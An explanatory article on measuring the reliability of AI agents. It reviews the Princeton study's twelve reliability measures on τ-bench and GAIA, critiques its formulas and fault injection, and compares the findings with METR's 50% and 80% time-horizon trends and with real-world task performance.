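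A company can measure this for itself by having people grade a random sample of real attempts. If they check 300 refunds and find six wrong decisions, the estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, because customers don't complain about every mistake, and some mistakes are in their favour. The company has to repeat the check regularly, since a document index can change overnight, as it did in the retrieval system that gave bad answers for 11 days.

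## Are more capable agents more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that the reliability of agents has improved much more slowly than their average success, so a company whose agent gets 2% of refunds wrong may gain less than it expects by waiting for a better model. METR, however, finds that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time have grown longer about as fast as the tasks they complete half the time. Both can be right because the two groups measure different things.

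### Twelve measures of reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet suit agents, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive or what conditions it will work under. Instead, they devised twelve measures covering four concerns from safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. Each measure is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

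| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 − the average difference between two attempts in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − the average share of edits that would turn one attempt's list of actions into another's |
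| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the typical variation in cost, time and tool calls, as a share of their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected faults ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
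| | Discrimination | AUROC, the chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety, because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

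The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They used the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that an earlier audit had found sound, and 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to browse the web, read files and run code. For each model and set of tasks, they did the following:

1. They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero if the model allowed it.
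2. They had GPT-4o reword each task five times, with the typos and abbreviations of real users.
3. They injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into tool calls at a rate of 20%.
4. They changed formats without changing the content, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM".
5. They asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
6. They had GPT-4o check the traces for broken rules and rate the severity of any errors.

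### Two years of small gains

Average success rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow fewer courses of action, which makes consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out other causes.

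Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. They chose similar types of action each time but in a different order. The resource scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, range from 0.68 to 0.81, so the time, money and tool calls used on the same task typically varied by about 20% to 40% of their mean.

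Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between attempts. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but they were not clearly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA.

Most agents coped well with injected faults and changed formats, but some were sensitive to wording, especially on GAIA. A reworded request in the airline tasks still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, but an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may begin a completely different search.

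The test itself may partly explain the high scores for faults. In the published code, the program that injects a fault retries the call up to three times before it returns an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. If the researchers ran the code as published, the agents would have received an error in only about 2% of their calls, not 20%.

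The rewordings were not always equivalent either. One example is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which answers part of the question.

Safety improved more clearly, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. However, the harm score may understate how serious the violations were. The instructions to GPT-4o describe a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high, giving the exposure of personal data as an example, but the score's formula treats that range as medium and gives it half the maximum weight.

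### When constant failure counts as consistency

An agent gets an outcome consistency of 1 for a task if it succeeds in all five attempts or fails all five, so an agent that never completes any task would have a perfect score. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted to separate consistency from ability. A shop can plan around an agent that always fails on exchanges, as in the earlier example of two refund agents, but not around one that fails at random. Their formula doesn't fully separate the two, though. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)²:

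| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |

A very weak agent is sure to look consistent because it fails almost every time, and it may look less consistent as its success rate rises towards 50%. This could explain part of the finding about smaller models. The researchers note that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they kept failing them.

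The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time but ranks fifth of 15 on outcome consistency, with 0.80. The highest score, 0.87, belongs to an agent that succeeds 79.0% of the time. The two look similar, but a customer would notice a large difference. With five attempts per task, the chance that two attempts at the same task have different outcomes is

0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency)

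The weaker agent succeeds on exactly one of two attempts 12.5% of the time, and the stronger agent does so 8.1% of the time. In half of these cases, the first attempt succeeds. After a success, the weaker agent therefore fails the next attempt 6.25 / 16.7 = 37% of the time, and the stronger agent only about 5% of the time. For a company that needs repeated success, pass^k is a suitable measure because repeated failure does not raise it.

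The preprint of the study used an incorrect formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, even if four of the five attempts succeeded. The final paper corrects the formula, so its figures are not comparable with those in the preprint.

### How large is the lag?

Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the correlation between average success and overall reliability is 0.92, and the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. More capable agents were therefore more reliable on these tests, but how much more is disputed.

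From the agent with the lowest overall score to the one with the highest, the success rate rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and the reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability seems to improve much less, but it also had less room to improve, since the weaker agent already had a robustness score of 0.92. Measured by distance from a perfect score, the better agent's failure rate is 70% lower and its reliability shortfall is 58% lower, so reliability still lags, but by much less. About three quarters of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, and very little comes from robustness.

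Small changes between generations of models are also hard to detect with 26 airline tasks. If an agent that used to succeed in all five attempts at one task now succeeds in three, its outcome consistency on τ-bench falls by almost 0.04.

The researchers used only one harness for each set of tasks, so the results might not hold in other harnesses. They plan to test the models in Claude Code and Codex. In earlier runs with the GAIA harness, agents could open a file containing the answers, and every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because a piece of software was missing. The researchers fixed both problems for the final version. They also warn that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the highest success rates.

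The study doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results in the customer-management tests are some evidence that newer models still vary from round to round. But it passed 78% of tasks in all three rounds, compared with the about 63% expected if it had the same chance of passing every task. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which makes them easier to plan for.

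### Can an agent tell when it has failed?

If an agent's confidence were a good guide to its success, a shop could have staff check only the refunds the agent was unsure about. This requires discrimination as well as calibration. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help staff choose which refunds to check.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models, but all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. On GAIA they were better calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that was consistently underconfident.

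Discrimination improved less. On GAIA, it hardly changed overall and got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, it was generally better in newer models, but most models' most confident attempts were no more accurate than a random selection of their attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions.

On Princeton's tracker, discrimination, which measures how well an agent's failed attempts can be told apart from its successful ones, ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The agent with the highest success rate, 80.0%, has the lowest discrimination, 0.54. A more capable agent can therefore fail less often and still give almost no warning of which attempts failed.

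A company may predict an agent's success better from its own test results than from the agent's stated confidence. Suppose an agent has an average success rate of a and always gives a as its confidence. Its Brier score would be 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.84 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. The tracker's most accurate agent scored 0.81, and only three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have with this rule. The rule gives every task the same confidence, so it can't pick out individual failures. The confidence scores of an agent with a discrimination of 0.75 could still help a company decide what to check first.

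The researchers got the confidence scores by asking the agents, because anyone who uses a commercial model can do this. A separate model that reads the trace, or a classifier trained on earlier failures, might predict failure better, although the monitors described earlier also had trouble doing so.

### Would a perfect agent need these measures?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that enough capability would make reliability redundant. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report 100% confidence every time. They accept this but argue that it matters only when accuracy is perfect, and current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep designing harder tests, so agents are likely to remain imperfect. As long as they do, two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways.

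This is a good reason to measure reliability separately when comparing similar agents, but it doesn't show that developers have to improve it separately. The correlation of 0.92 suggests that much of reliability comes with capability. The objection also partly holds well before an agent is perfect, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time can't have an outcome consistency below 0.81.

But even at 95%, a shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day would get 50 wrong, and it would matter a great deal whether staff could predict which ones. The researchers therefore want the required reliability to depend on how much the agent does by itself. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody checks it.

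They also say that consistency may not always be desirable. Someone looking for new ideas may want a different answer each time and can leave that measure out.

### The same trend at 50% and 80%

On its page of current measurements, METR describes the trends for 50% and 80% time horizons as "very similar" and expects higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend.

The 50% horizons have grown quickly, but each estimate is imprecise. The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 update. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

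| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the upper end of the last interval is far beyond that. The rate of growth is more certain than the individual horizons. METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in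 the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

It is harder to tell whether the 80% horizon has kept pace. On METR's older set of tasks, o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, and GPT-5 had horizons of 137 and 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The ratio between the two horizons rose from 4.6 to 5.5, but the measurements are too imprecise for this to mean much.

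For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon, which was only a little over an hour. But the choice of curve could account for all of the widening between the two horizons. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both changes applied in full, a ratio of ten would shrink to about three. METR's data are therefore compatible with similar trends in the two horizons but don't rule out a growing gap.

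If the trends are similar, agents become more reliable at any fixed task. With METR's logistic curve and a slope of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour fails about 14% of ten-minute tasks. The failure rate falls to 4% with a horizon of four hours and to 1.4% with one of 12 hours.

Reliability would still lag behind capability, but by a constant amount of time. With the same slope, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it must double twice to reach the same length. At 131 days per doubling, agents would reach 80% success on a given task about nine months after they reached 50%, and 99% almost two and a half years after. The 99% figure is only an illustration, because a slightly different slope would change it greatly.

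These results are more consistent with the Princeton study than the two headlines suggest. Rabanser and colleagues also found that more accurate agents scored higher. The agents' slow progress on outcome consistency and discrimination is compatible with a falling failure rate, because METR doesn't measure whether an agent can identify its own failures or how it responds to a reworded request.

### Outside the tests

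METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can grade. Agents do worse on the messier work that companies give them, and the difference may be larger at high levels of reliability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. An average over these tasks would be a poor guide to the agents' reliability on any one kind.

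*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the commentator Ramez Naam, uses data from OpenAI and Google to compare real work with forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. For matching models, Naam puts the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

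These factors are probably too uncertain to use for planning. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a separate index of model capability, not from a METR measurement, and it is well above METR's limit of 16 hours. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, it can't reach 80%, however capable it is.

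If OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of internal tasks that take two to four hours, but succeed 80% of the time only on those of about 12 minutes, their 50% horizon is roughly ten or more times their 80% horizon. On METR's original tasks, the ratio was about five. This comparison is rough because the two OpenAI figures may describe different models or months, but it is consistent with the Princeton finding that reliability improved less on GAIA's open-ended questions than on the airline tasks.

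METR has begun to test such work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, included longer, more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, progress remained exponential on tasks that a program can check, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless came "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

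Progress in software also doesn't guarantee reliability in other kinds of work. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. This was partly because the models had trouble perceiving the screen. An agent that can reliably write the code for a refund system may still be unable to reliably process a refund by clicking through its screens.
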